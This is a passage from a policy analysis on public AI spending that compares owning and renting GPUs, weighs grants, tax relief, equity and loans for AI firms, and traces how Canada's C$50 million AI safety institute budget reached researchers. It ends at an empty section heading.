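The choice between owning and renting depends heavily on how busy the chips will be. Suppose a government spends US$100 million on H100s at US$50,000 per installed chip, which buys 2,000. A single H100 card cost US$25,000 to US$35,000 in July 2026, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that rents out chips. The rest of the US$50,000 has to cover servers, networking, storage and a share of the building. If the machine lasts four years and users fill 70% of its hours, the cost is:

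2,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 4 years × 70% = 49.1 million accelerator-hours

US$100 million ÷ 49.1 million = US$2.04 per hour

Power and staff would add US$22 million over the four years. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, so electricity at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about US$2.5 million a year. Twenty staff at US$150,000 each would cost another US$3 million a year.

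| Utilisation | Hours used in four years | Purchase cost per hour used | Cost with power and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 59.6m | US$1.68 | US$2.05 |
| 70% | 49.1m | US$2.04 | US$2.49 |
| 55% | 38.5m | US$2.59 | US$3.17 |
| 40% | 28.0m | US$3.57 | US$4.35 |

Hourly rental prices for the H100 depend on how they are measured. Sarı's November 2026 median was US$3.92 for chips rented on demand and US$3.26 for reserved ones. These are list prices, and buyers often pay less. In mid-October, an index of transactions stood at US$2.74, while the advertised median was US$3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

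At 70% utilisation, the public machine costs much less than renting on demand. At 40%, it costs more than the on-demand median, because customers who rent by the hour don't pay for idle time. The two cost the same at about 44%, provided on-demand chips are available when users want them.

The comparison changes when a government reserves chips in bulk, because it pays for every hour, used or not. Renting 2,000 H100s continuously for four years at US$2.74 per chip per hour would cost US$192 million, against US$122 million to own and run them. Owning is cheaper as long as the average rental price stays above US$1.74. The October 2025 contract price was slightly lower, at US$1.70, so a government buying then might reasonably have expected renting to be cheaper. That expectation would have been wrong, but only because demand for AI surged in the following months. A government that can't forecast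 prices could own enough chips for its steady demand and rent more for the peaks.

### How long the chips stay useful

The calculation assumes that the chips are useful for four years, which puts the purchase cost at US$2.04 per hour at 70% utilisation. At the same utilisation, the cost rises to US$2.72 if the chips last three years and US$4.08 if they last two, and falls to US$1.63 if they last five.

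Old chips lose value because new ones do more work for the same money; they seldom stop working. In the example, running an old chip costs about 31 US cents for each hour it is available, while buying and running a replacement at the same price costs US$1.74. The replacement would have to do more than five and a half times as much work for switching off the old chip to save money. If the building has no spare power or space, the old chip has to be replaced sooner, because it takes up capacity that a better one could use.

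Recent prices suggest that chips stay useful for longer than many buyers feared. In Sarı's index, the A100, from 2020, still costs US$1.94 an hour, and the V100, from 2017, costs 99 US cents. Ornn Data, which sells computing price data, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) that open-weight models keep older chips in demand because people can run them cheaply on old hardware. But these prices come from a year of shortage, and a glut would presumably lower prices for the oldest chips first.

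A chip's useful life also depends on its users. A linguist who fine-tunes small models may be content with a six-year-old chip, whereas a laboratory trying to keep up with the latest training methods may want to leave for newer hardware after two years. A government can reduce the risk by buying in stages. If it adds 500 chips a year instead of 2,000 at once, it always has some recent ones and can change supplier when prices move. However, the machine is smaller at the start, which rules out the largest jobs for several years. Canada's department asks bidders to describe how they would phase their purchases and to provide a depreciation schedule to March 2033.

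### What the money can and can't buy

The US$100 million machine would provide about 12 million used hours a year. Meta reported that training the smallest of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024 took about 1.5 million H100-hours, or a little over six weeks of the machine's time. The largest took about 31 million, which would occupy the machine for two and a half years, and the model would be out of date by then. Companies now train models with far more computing than that. A public machine of this size can support hundreds of research projects and some useful specialised models, but it can't produce a rival to the leading ones.

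Even much larger public sums don't change this. If Canada's supercomputer builder spent 80% of its C$890 million on equipment at the example's price, it would get about 10,500 chips drawing 15 megawatts, while the telecoms company Bell plans a 1,200-megawatt data centre in Saskatchewan. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including governments, owned the remaining 29%.

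Canada's 2026 budget pledged power on a different scale: 500 megawatts, enough to run more than 350,000 H100s. At US$50,000 each, those would cost about US$18 billion. Newer chips draw more power, so the same supply would run fewer of them. The government's AI budget is far below US$18 billion, so it plans to rely on guarantees. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* invited proposals for data centres of more than 100 megawatts, so four or five projects could meet the whole pledge.

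The pledge may affect who gets capacity more than how much developers build. Data-centre developers can currently choose among many customers. Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab told BetaKit, "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price." If a guarantee gets a small firm into a data centre that the developer would have built anyway, the firm takes another customer's place. That benefits Canadian start-ups, but the government shouldn't count all 500 megawatts as new supply.

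The pledge could also look small by the time it is delivered. Former government adviser Sean Mullin thinks 500 megawatts is a lot now but may be only a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029.

### Sharing out the hours

Allocation rules determine who benefits from the purchase. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* page lists four criteria for assessing start-ups: strategic relevance to the UK, a path to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a material need for compute. These are reasonable for picking promising companies, but a firm that could manage with little compute scores badly on the last criterion, so they reward large requests when compute hours are scarce.

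A shared machine probably needs at least two queues. Small requests, say up to 5,000 hours, can get a quick check in the order they arrive, because a full review would cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. Larger requests need expert reviewers who can tell whether the method will work and whether the applicant has asked for too much. The operator can release large awards in instalments and take back hours that a project doesn't use within three months, which also discourages applicants from asking for more than they need.

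Charging companies for compute also gives them a reason not to waste machine time. In the example, power and staff cost about 45 US cents per hour used. A company that pays this much still gets a large subsidy, since the chips are free. Academic users could pay nothing or a token amount. Canada's department requires bidders for the supercomputer to set aside some of the hours for industry, and suggests charging companies for private work and using the income for maintenance and new hardware.

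### Hours for safety research

Safety researchers may lose out on shared compute under ordinary allocation rules. A project that looks for dangerous behaviour in a model seldom promises sales or new jobs, so reviewers who rank proposals on economic benefit will put it near the bottom. The government can correct this by reserving a fixed share of the compute hours for safety research.

In the example, a 10% reserve would provide 4.9 million hours over four years, the equivalent of 140 chips running continuously. Its share of the full cost would be about US$12 million, or US$3 million a year. That would be a large addition to a small safety institute's budget, but few other users would notice the loss.

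Existing schemes have mostly used weaker methods. When Britain set up its safety institute in 2023, it promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource. Priority moves a team to the front of the queue, which helps when a new model needs urgent testing, but it doesn't guarantee any hours or help university groups outside the institute. The American pilot devoted its first call to safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which protected safety projects from competition, but only for that round. Canada's guide for its supercomputer includes safe and responsible use of AI among the activities it can fund, but it requires a portion only for industry, not for safety.

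The operator can lend out unused reserved hours on condition that a safety team can interrupt the job and take them back. This addresses the common objection that reserved hours will sit idle while other researchers wait. Cloud companies already sell interruptible time, at a discount of about 46% for chips like the H100 in Sarı's index, so many users evidently accept these terms. Jobs that save their progress regularly lose little when they are interrupted.

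The reserve needs its own reviewers and a clear definition of safety research, or companies will relabel ordinary product testing to qualify. It also needs a separate, secure part of the machine for work such as testing whether a model can write malicious software. The Canadian guide already requires separate environments for open research, industry and sensitive data, and these could serve this purpose.

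Public chips are most useful for experiments on open-weight models and on small models that researchers train themselves. Companies rarely let anyone copy their closed models onto an outside machine, so researchers need access agreements and credits to test them. An institute that tests mainly closed models should ask for a smaller reserve and more money for model access.

### Running the machine and replacing it

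**Idle chips** are the easiest failure to detect if the operator measures them properly. A job can occupy 64 chips while doing useful work on only ten, yet all 64 are included in the usual utilisation figure. The operator should publish both the share of chips occupied and the share doing useful work. In the example, utilisation below 44% means that renting on demand would have been cheaper. A new machine needs time to attract users, so low utilisation is alarming in the second year but not in the first quarter. Very high utilisation can also be a problem, because at 95% the queue may be so long that researchers give up.

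A few users can take most of the hours without breaking any rule, because they write better applications. India deliberately gave one company, Sarvam, 4,096 H100s for six months to build a national language model. That is over a tenth of the 38,000 chips in the pool and a larger share of its computing power, since many of the other chips are weaker. Concentrating hours can be right if the government has chosen the project openly and can say what it expects in return, but concentration that nobody chose is a bad sign. Publishing the share of hours that goes to the ten largest users, and the number of first-time users, makes the difference visible.

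**Too few support staff** will keep newcomers away. A physicist who has used supercomputers for years can start at once, but a hospital team may need weeks of help to make its software run on many chips. Canada plans to fund user support and training separately from construction, which protects that money from construction overruns. Running costs look harder to cover, because the department will usually allow at most 15% of the money, or 20% in some cases, for operating expenses such as administrative salaries, rent and utilities. In the example, power and staff over seven years would take 28% of the total. The Canadian operator will probably need income from companies or money from a province to fill the gap.

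**No money for replacement** is the failure that takes longest to appear. Maintaining a machine worth US$100 million, as in the example, requires about US$25 million a year for new chips, on top of US$5.5 million for power and staff. If the finance ministry approves only the first US$100 million, then by the fourth year the country will have a national service with thousands of users and no way to continue it. A ministry that can't commit to the full US$30 million or so a year should buy a smaller machine or rent.

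## Funding commercial innovation

Compute vouchers cover only one of an AI company's costs. Governments also give firms cash, loans and advice, cut their taxes, and buy their shares and products.

| Instrument | What the government puts in | Who picks the firms | What the government gets back | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | Cash for a set project | Officials and expert reviewers | Nothing directly | The firm would have done the work anyway |
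| Research tax relief | Lost tax, plus cash for loss-making firms | Nobody, since any eligible firm can claim | Nothing directly | Firms relabel ordinary work as research |
| Equity | Cash for shares | A state fund or a private manager | A share of any profit | The fund backs weak firms or displaces private investors |
| Loan | Cash | A bank's credit officers | Repayment with interest | Firms default, or could have borrowed elsewhere |
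| Adoption advice | Advisers' time, often with a small grant | Regional agencies | Nothing directly | The firm files the advice and changes nothing |
| First customer | The price of a product | The department that needs it | The product | A trial never leads to a real order |

### What a C$100 million grant scheme buys

Suppose a scheme gives C$500,000 to each of 200 projects, and 60% of them would have gone ahead anyway. Only 80 projects are new:

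C$100 million ÷ 200 = C$500,000 per project funded

C$100 million ÷ 80 = C$1.25 million per new project

If each project employs five people, the minister can announce 1,000 jobs at C$100,000 each. The scheme created 400 of them, at C$250,000 each.

| Share that would have gone ahead anyway | New projects | Cost of each new project |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | C$0.63m |
| 40% | 120 | C$0.83m |
| 60% | 80 | C$1.25m |
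| 80% | 40 | C$2.5m |
| 90% | 20 | C$5m |

The firms' owners and staff have the C$60 million that went to the other 120 projects, but the government can no longer spend it on chips or safety research. The grants may also have made some of those projects larger. If the 120 projects grew by 10% on average as a result, that is worth another 12 projects, and the cost per new project falls to C$1.09 million. If instead a quarter of the 80 new projects only started by hiring engineers away from equally good work elsewhere, the cost rises to C$1.67 million.

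Officials could lower the 60% share of projects that would have gone ahead anyway by choosing applicants that investors have turned down, but more of those will fail. Suppose the scheme funds 200 projects. At the 60% share, if half of the projects succeed, the scheme produces 40 successes that would not otherwise have happened. With riskier applicants, perhaps only 30% would have gone ahead anyway, but if only a quarter succeed, the scheme produces 35. The scheme should therefore aim for the most additional successes, even if that sometimes means choosing projects with lower additionality.

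### Small first grants and large second ones

The 60% is invented. A real scheme can't find its own figure by asking recipients, because they have an incentive to say they needed the money. The best evidence comes from the US Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), which paid out about US$2.5 billion in 2017. In 2013 a firm could win up to US$150,000 for nine months of early work ("Phase 1") and then apply for up to US$1 million more ("Phase 2"). The government takes no shares and doesn't require private investors to match the money.

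*Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 firms that applied for grants from two of the department's energy offices between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition before they knew how many would win. Firms that narrowly won were therefore very similar to firms that narrowly lost, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant.

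Phase 1 winners ended up with about 19% more employees, 15% more revenue and 11% higher wages than they would have had without the grant. Their patents, weighted by later citations, rose by about 250%. According to Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), their chance of later raising venture capital rose from 10% to 19%. At US$150,000 a grant, that is about US$1.7 million for each additional firm that raised venture capital.

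Phase 2 grants did much worse than Phase 1 grants. They cost almost seven times as much and doubled cited patents, but had no detectable effect on jobs, revenue or wages. The evidence for Phase 2 is weaker because there were too few applicants to compare near-winners with near-losers, but the resulting bias should make the grants look better than they were.

Part of the explanation is that almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and these were disproportionately firms that had raised venture capital, as Howell reports in NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*. Phase 2 barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were more than half owned by investors, which excluded many of the most promising ones.

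Repeat winners are another problem because each previous award reduced the effect of a new one on patents by 20%. Seven companies had each applied more than 50 times. Capping awards per firm would be an inexpensive reform.

These results apply only partly to AI. Investors find new energy technology very hard to assess, which is one reason a small grant helped so much. An AI start-up with a working product can often show it to a customer within weeks, so more of the firms that win AI grants would probably have found the money elsewhere. Patents are also a poor measure of progress in software. US$150,000 rents only about four H100 chips for a year at November 2026 on-demand prices, which is enough to adapt a model but not to train a large one. The results apply best where investors are slow to commit, such as AI for hospitals or new materials.

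The money itself seems to matter more than the government's approval. Santoleri et al. studied a European scheme similar to SBIR and found large benefits from the grants, but none from a "quality stamp" without cash. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, also concluded that approval probably doesn't explain the American results, and found larger effects for firms short of money.

Budgets for competitions leave out the cost of applicants' time. Howell was told that an SBIR application can take one or two employees two months. The average competition had 11 applicants and 1.7 winners. If every applicant spent that long, each award would take 13 to 26 person-months of applicants' work. At US$8,000 a month, that would cost US$104,000 to US$207,000, roughly the size of the Phase 1 grant. Screening out the weakest applicants early with a short first form would save firms a good deal of this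 work.

### Tax relief

Tax relief supports research without a competition. Under the British rules of 2008, a small or medium-sized firm that spent £100 on research could deduct £175 from its taxable profit, and a larger one £130. A small firm with no profit could take a cash payment instead.

In August 2008 Britain doubled the size limits for its more generous rate of research tax relief, raising the limit on assets from €43 million to €86 million. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared firms just below the new asset limit with firms just above it. The higher rate raised patenting by about 76%, and firms working on similar technologies also patented more. They estimate that the relief produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of lost tax between 2006 and 2011.

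The tax authority's own evaluations, however, suggest that £1 of tax relief leads to less extra research at small firms than at larger ones. HMRC's *Evaluation of the research and development expenditure credit* (2020) found £2.40 to £2.70 of extra research per £1 under the scheme used mainly by larger companies. For the small-firm scheme, a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament gives a range of £0.60 to £1.28, and no more than £1 for firms that took the relief as cash.

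The two findings are compatible because a firm with about €86 million of assets is "small" only under the tax rules and has little in common with a ten-person start-up. AI start-ups usually lose money in their early years, so they belong to the group that took the cash, where £1 of public money bought at most £1 of research. Tax relief therefore looks better suited to helping an established manufacturer develop its own AI than to helping a new AI company.

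R&D tax relief is also easy to abuse. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study of Chinese firms in which about 30% of the additional research was relabelled ordinary spending. In Britain, error and fraud accounted for 17.6% of the relief in 2021–22, or £1.34 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). That is more than twice the country's October 2026 AI package. After tighter checks, the rate fell to 6.4% in 2023–24, though it was still 11.1% in the small-firm scheme, according to the accountancy firm Azets. The National Audit Office still qualified the tax authority's 2025–26 accounts because of error and fraud in these reliefs. Much software work is hard to classify as either research or routine development, so AI claims will probably be among the harder ones to check.

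Tax relief for investors has a worse record. Many American states give tax credits to "angels", individuals who invest their own money in young companies. In the NBER summary, Howell reports that the credits increased angel investments by about 18% but produced no detectable rise in new high-tech firms or jobs. Some of the angels were insiders or relatives of the founder who would have invested anyway. Professional investors hardly responded, because a tax credit makes little difference when they are hoping for one enormous success. These findings matter for Canada, which in its 2026 strategy told the finance department to look for ways to get people to reinvest their technology gains in AI start-ups.

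### Buying shares

A government that buys shares in a company can profit if the company succeeds, but it has to be as good as private investors at judging companies. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2010) examined 21,852 firms in 25 countries that first raised venture capital between 2000 and 2008. It counted a firm as successful if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange, unless the price was known to be less than investors had put in.

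About 19% of firms with some government-backed venture capital succeeded, compared with 15% of those with only private venture capital. The government's share made a large difference. After allowing for country, industry and year, firms that got less than half of their venture capital from government-backed funds did better than privately funded ones, while firms that got more than half, but not all, did worse. Oddly, firms with only government-backed venture capital did about as well as those with only private venture capital, and the study offers no good explanation for this.

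Majority government funding did poorly mainly in years when private venture capital was plentiful, as it probably is for AI now. A minority government share had an advantage only when the government supported privately run funds, for example through matching money or tax credits, and not when the state owned the funds outright.

The study can't fully rule out that government-backed funds chose different firms to begin with. It also counts a sale to an American buyer as a success, although such a sale is a failure under Canada's strategy, which aims to keep companies at home. According to the Government of Canada, nearly 70% of Canadian-led start-ups end up with their headquarters abroad.

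Whether state money displaces private money is less clear. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found some signs of displacement in Canada. The later version of the international study (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that markets with more government-backed funding also had more venture capital per firm. Both findings may be right, because more than half of the Canadian firms in the international data had government-backed money, compared with about 5% of the American ones, so Canada had less room to add public money without displacing private investors.

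China provides the largest test in AI itself. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traced US$912 billion in government venture funds, which made about a quarter of their investments in AI firms. The AI firms these funds chose had produced less software than those private investors chose, but then increased their output faster. When both invested in the same firm, the government invested first in 71% of cases, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

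It is unclear how much of this growth the state's investment caused, because firms that start with little software can grow quickly in percentage terms, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done without the money. Private investors may also have followed because a government stake suggested that officials would treat the firm well. That signal matters much less where firms depend less on official favour, which may be why approval without cash had no effect in Europe.

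### Loans, advice and orders

The Business Development Bank's C$500 million programme, LIFT, lends to smaller Canadian firms that want to adopt AI. If firms fail to repay 8% of the money, and the bank charges one percentage point less than the government's borrowing cost for five years, the loans cost the public about C$65 million. But a firm that could have borrowed from a commercial bank gains only the lower interest rate. Loans suit a factory buying an inspection system that will pay for itself, but are a poor fit for a research company that may have nothing to sell for years.

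Of the Canadian firms that don't use AI, 78% say they can't see how it would benefit what they sell. An adviser who has installed the same system in a similar firm might be able to show them, but a cheaper loan won't. The adviser should also be free to conclude that a firm doesn't need AI, which rules out paying advisers for each firm that adopts it.

When the government is a company's first customer, it gets a product for its money, and the company gets revenue and a reference to show other buyers. The US Air Force has tried two ways of doing this. Its ordinary SBIR competitions specified exactly what it wanted, such as a replacement for a particular silver paint on aircraft. After 2018 it also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and three co-authors compared winners with losers in both types. Winning an open competition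 made it more likely that the military would adopt the technology and that the firm would raise venture capital. Winning an ordinary one had no measurable effect on either outcome.

This probably carries over to AI better than the energy results do, because officials often don't know what current models can do. A hospital system should ask for shorter emergency department waits and let firms decide how to achieve them. It will need staff who can judge very different proposals, which is harder than checking them against a specification. Large orders also shape what companies build. Beraja and colleagues point to China's purchases of facial recognition, which stimulated innovation in a technology many people want less of.

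### Canada's and Britain's programmes

Canada's regional development agencies run the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative. The 2026 strategy added C$500 million to the initiative's original C$200 million but did not report the results of the original funding. The agencies know their local firms, but they also have to spread funding across regions, which makes it harder to refuse a weak application from a region that submits few.

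The strategy describes its promises in much more detail than its results. It expects AI adoption to create "up to 250,000" jobs by 2031 in one passage and "over 250,000" in another. It also promises up to 90,000 AI-related job opportunities for young people, half of them through existing student-placement and summer-job schemes. It values a 3% rise in GDP at nearly C$200 billion, but 3% of Canada's GDP is about C$100 billion a year, so the larger figure presumably covers several years. The job figures don't distinguish jobs created by the strategy from those that would have appeared anyway.

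The **innovation clusters**, in which companies and researchers share the cost of projects, show that such promises may not be met. The government originally offered five clusters up to C$950 million and expected them to create 50,000 jobs and add C$50 billion to GDP over ten years. In 2020 Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer found that the clusters were spending more slowly than planned and were unlikely to reach the GDP target. The AI cluster, Scale AI, has since helped fund a satellite system for finding invasive species on farms. The strategy forecasts that the system could raise crop yields by up to 50% "when deployed at scale".

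Riehl reported in June 2026 that officials had promised more details about the planned C$500 million growth fund. The head of Canada's venture capital association said that the measures could attract private investment if "done right". The evidence on government venture capital suggests that this would mean private managers choose the companies, private investors put in at least half of the money in every round, and the state never holds a controlling stake. Such rules are common. Bai, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Dance Between Government and Private Investors*, looked at 755 public programmes for financing start-ups and found that governments mostly work with private investors through joint investments and matching requirements.

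The fund's size should also limit expectations. Canadian AI companies raised $3.1 billion in venture capital in 2025. Spread over five years, the fund would add about 3% a year to that amount. It could make a real difference to perhaps ten companies.

A state unit chooses the companies for Britain's Sovereign AI Fund itself, an arrangement that had the weakest results in the international data. The fund has made too few investments for anyone to measure its effect on firms yet. But if the unit scores every applicant for investment or compute and keeps the scores of those it rejects, an economist can repeat Howell's comparison in three years at almost no cost. Canada could do the same with both its programmes.

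### Paying for adoption or for new companies

A country can benefit from AI without developing its own. Most of the gain from electricity went to the businesses that used it, and the same will probably be true of AI. But only about 8% of Canada's small and medium-sized firms have adopted AI, compared with 18% in France and 26% in Germany.

The evidence that AI raises output is strongest for particular uses. At a Toronto hospital, unexpected deaths on a ward fell by 26% after staff began using a system that warns them when a patient is getting worse. An AI note-taker lets some emergency doctors in Alberta see up to 20% more patients per shift. The engineering company Maya HTT reports an average 17% rise in output from more than 200 industrial installations. But the government chose these examples for its strategy because they went well, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that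 other changes at the hospital reduced deaths. For the whole economy, the strategy cites forecasts that AI will raise labour productivity by 0.3% to 1.1% a year, not counting any effect of the strategy itself. If those forecasts are right, much of the benefit will come even without government spending.

The main weakness in the case for adoption subsidies is that firms using AI well keep most of the gain, so they already have a reason to pay for it. The government wants 60% of businesses to use AI by 2034, up from 12% in 2025. It may well reach that target simply because ordinary office software will include AI, in which case reaching it would not show that the programme had worked.

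New AI companies have a better claim to public money in theory, because their research has spillovers. But a company may leave after the country has funded its research, often taking tax revenue and senior jobs with it. Some of the knowledge remains, because former employees stay and start other firms.

The C$500 million for the regional initiative comes to about C$35 for each of the 14.3 million people who work in Canada's smaller businesses. The money can't cover their software and shouldn't be spent on it. It could fund a few hundred careful trials in ordinary firms such as bakeries, machine shops and dental practices, with all the results published, including the failures. A credible trial helps every machine shop that reads the results, rather than just the one receiving a subsidy, and no single firm has a reason to pay for that wider benefit. If more firms apply than the programme can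 afford to support, choosing among the suitable ones by lottery would make it possible to measure what the support achieved.

A government with C$100 million for firms might reasonably put most of it into published trials and small first grants for companies new to public funding. It should buy shares only alongside private investors. This division is a judgement, since no study directly compares adoption support with company-building.

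### Attaching safety conditions

A government that is paying a firm can ask for safety work in return. It can refuse to fund some uses, or hold back the last 20% of a grant until an independent tester has examined the product. It can also require the firm to report serious incidents or to give the national safety institute access to its model. If the government owns shares in the firm, it can write these duties into the investment agreement so that they last as long as it holds the shares, whereas grant conditions usually end with the grant.

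If an independent test costs C$30,000 and takes C$12,000 of an engineer's time, the total is 8.4% of a C$500,000 grant. If the earlier scheme paid to test all 200 of its projects, it would spend C$8.4 million and could fund about 17 fewer grants. A tool that maps soil doesn't need the same test as one that advises doctors on drug doses, and testing only the 30 riskiest projects would cost C$1.3 million, or two or three fewer grants.

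The larger problem may be that some firms don't apply. Phase 2 of SBIR lost many of its best candidates because of its eligibility rules, and a company with several eager investors can refuse a grant that comes with months of paperwork. The government can reduce this risk by paying for the test itself and by choosing tests that hospitals or banks would demand anyway. Paying small firms for safety work also fits Tsoy's result that subsidies to the companies adapting a model can improve safety more than a small subsidy to its supplier.

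The European Union has tried a mild version of this in Horizon Europe, its main research programme. Applicants must complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions about AI, and reviewers can add requirements before the EU signs the grant. This makes applicants think about risks early, but a firm's assessment of its own product is much weaker than an independent test.

Canada's 2026 strategy plans a certificate for trustworthy AI products but announces no safety conditions for the growth fund or the regional initiative. A simple condition would be to require the certificate before the final grant payment, provided that certification involves real testing. This would affect only firms that want the money, and the companies that build the most powerful models don't need a C$500,000 grant. Such conditions can therefore make hospital software safer but will do almost nothing about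 the most severe risks.

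## What a small first safety budget can achieve

Canada's safety institute began with C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. It is a useful case for governments planning a small first safety budget because they can use public records to trace much of the money from the ministry to the researchers.

### From C$50 million to 18 people

Three organisations share the money. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), an office inside the innovation ministry (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, or ISED) oversees the research agenda and deals with other countries' institutes. The National Research Council, the government's own research organisation, runs projects that ministers ask for, for example on cybersecurity. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a non-profit body in Toronto,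 funds researchers outside government. Brooks (2024), in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, puts CIFAR's part at C$27 million, or 54% of the total. The ministry and the research council have the rest:

C$50m − C$27m = C$23m

C$23m ÷ 5 years = C$4.6m a year

C$4.6m ÷ C$250,000 = 18 people

The C$250,000 is an assumed full annual cost per employee, including salary, pension, equipment and office space. At that rate, C$4.6 million would fund at most 18 posts, but it also has to pay for computing, travel and contractors. If those take a fifth of the money, about 15 posts remain. If six of the 15 people handle policy, administration and foreign partners, nine can test models.

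British spending suggests that even nine may be optimistic. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, gave the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025–26, and DSIT reports that the institute has grown to over 100 technical staff. That is up to £660,000 (about C$1.2 million) per technical employee, which also covers computing, grants and other staff. At that rate, C$4.6 million would support about four technical specialists. Canada should manage more, since CIFAR pays for outside research from its own share. But a ministry that divides its budget by salary alone will overestimate how many technical specialists it can support.

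### How C$27 million became C$2.4 million

CIFAR's agreement with the ministry runs from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, according to ISED's *Grants and Contributions*. Spread evenly, its funding would come to about C$6.1 million a year. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. That is 9% of the agreement's funding and less than 40% of that yearly amount.

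Awarding the money took time. The prime minister announced the C$50 million in April 2024, but the ministry and CIFAR did not have an agreement until November. CIFAR named a research council on 3 February 2025 and gave applicants until 27 February to submit their first proposals (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Reviewers then had to read the proposals, and the winners had to hire people. CIFAR also planned larger grants of up to C$700,000 for networks of researchers, lasting two or three years. It expected to open that competition in late February 2025 and launched the networks in November.

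CIFAR gave ten projects C$100,000 each for one year, or C$1 million in all. Two networks at the maximum of C$700,000 each would account for the other C$1.4 million of the C$2.4 million total.

The 2025 figure can therefore mislead in both directions. It includes network money that researchers will go on spending until 2027 or 2028, so they had less than C$2.4 million to spend in 2025. It also leaves out the money CIFAR committed soon afterwards. In February 2026, CIFAR gave four more projects C$165,000 each for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In March, it awarded over C$1 million to another eight (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). By then, the programme had committed between C$4.1 million and C$4.7 million to 24 projects, or 15–17% of its money, and 32% of the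 agreement's time had passed.

CIFAR was still behind an even pace, though by less than these percentages suggest, because project grants are only part of what the C$27 million pays for. The money also helps Canada's three national AI institutes hire scientists to work on safety (Hemmadi, 2024, *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*). That hiring took time too. Amii, in Edmonton, spent 2025 building a team of five: a leader, two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral researcher. Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, writes that the team was moving "into execution" in 2026.

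The government's accounts give a much more favourable picture because they record money as spent once it reaches an intermediary, even if no researcher has received it. Public Accounts of Canada's *Section 18* (2025) shows that Parliament approved C$3 million for CIFAR's safety work in 2024–25 and that the ministry had paid out C$2,999,545 of it by 31 March 2025. The deadline for the first proposals had passed only a month earlier, so most of the money was presumably still held by CIFAR. Anyone judging such a programme needs the intermediary's accounts too.

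The agreement's end date also limits when projects can start. A one-year project has to start by March 2028 to finish within the agreement, and a three-year network would have had to start by March 2026. CIFAR either has to commit most of its money in the middle of the period or get an extension. A ministry can avoid this at no extra cost by letting projects that start on time finish after the agreement ends.

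### What the projects have produced

The clearest result from the first year is a study by the Vector Institute in Toronto, which tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. Mila, the national institute in Montreal, set up a studio to research companion chatbots and build safeguards for vulnerable users. A third project, CIPHER, is developing a system to help civil-society groups detect coordinated disinformation, in which people check the AI's work.

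CIFAR chose these examples for a review of its own programme, and Davidson doesn't report that any company changed a product or any minister changed a decision because of them. It would be reasonable to ask for such changes by 2028, but not from one-year grants in their first year.

Some of the newer projects could make everyone's tests better. Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is working on failures so rare that ordinary testing never sees them. If a tester runs n independent conversations with a model and none goes wrong, then with 95% confidence:

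failure rate < 3/n (approximately)

After ten thousand clean conversations, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could pass this test and still fail as many as 300 times a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million clean conversations. Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. If they work, an institute with little money could draw much stronger conclusions from the same number of tests.

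The other projects cover Indigenous control of data, political persuasion by chatbots, the false empathy of AI systems in medicine, and certificates for AI that does professional work. The programme's directors said in a 2025 webinar that it would start with present and emerging harms rather than the possibility that AI threatens humanity's survival. They also wanted to build a community of safety researchers, and Davidson counts more than 55 experts in the first year. A wide spread of topics makes sense for that purpose. But none of the 24 projects is set up to answer a minister who needs to know within a week whether a new model can break into a power company's network.

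That kind of answer has to come from the in-house team, whose public record is thinner. The team co-led work on AI-generated content at the first meeting of the international network of institutes, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024), and it takes part in joint tests with other countries. The institute's overview of its work, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, lists a first blog post dated 8 July 2026, almost 20 months after the launch. The post advises evaluators on what information to publish about their tests. In 2026 the AI minister, Evan Solomon, also had the institute look at OpenAI's protocols, according to CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*. Outsiders rarely see this kind of valuable advisory work, so a short list of publications may understate what the team has done.

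### Institutes of other sizes

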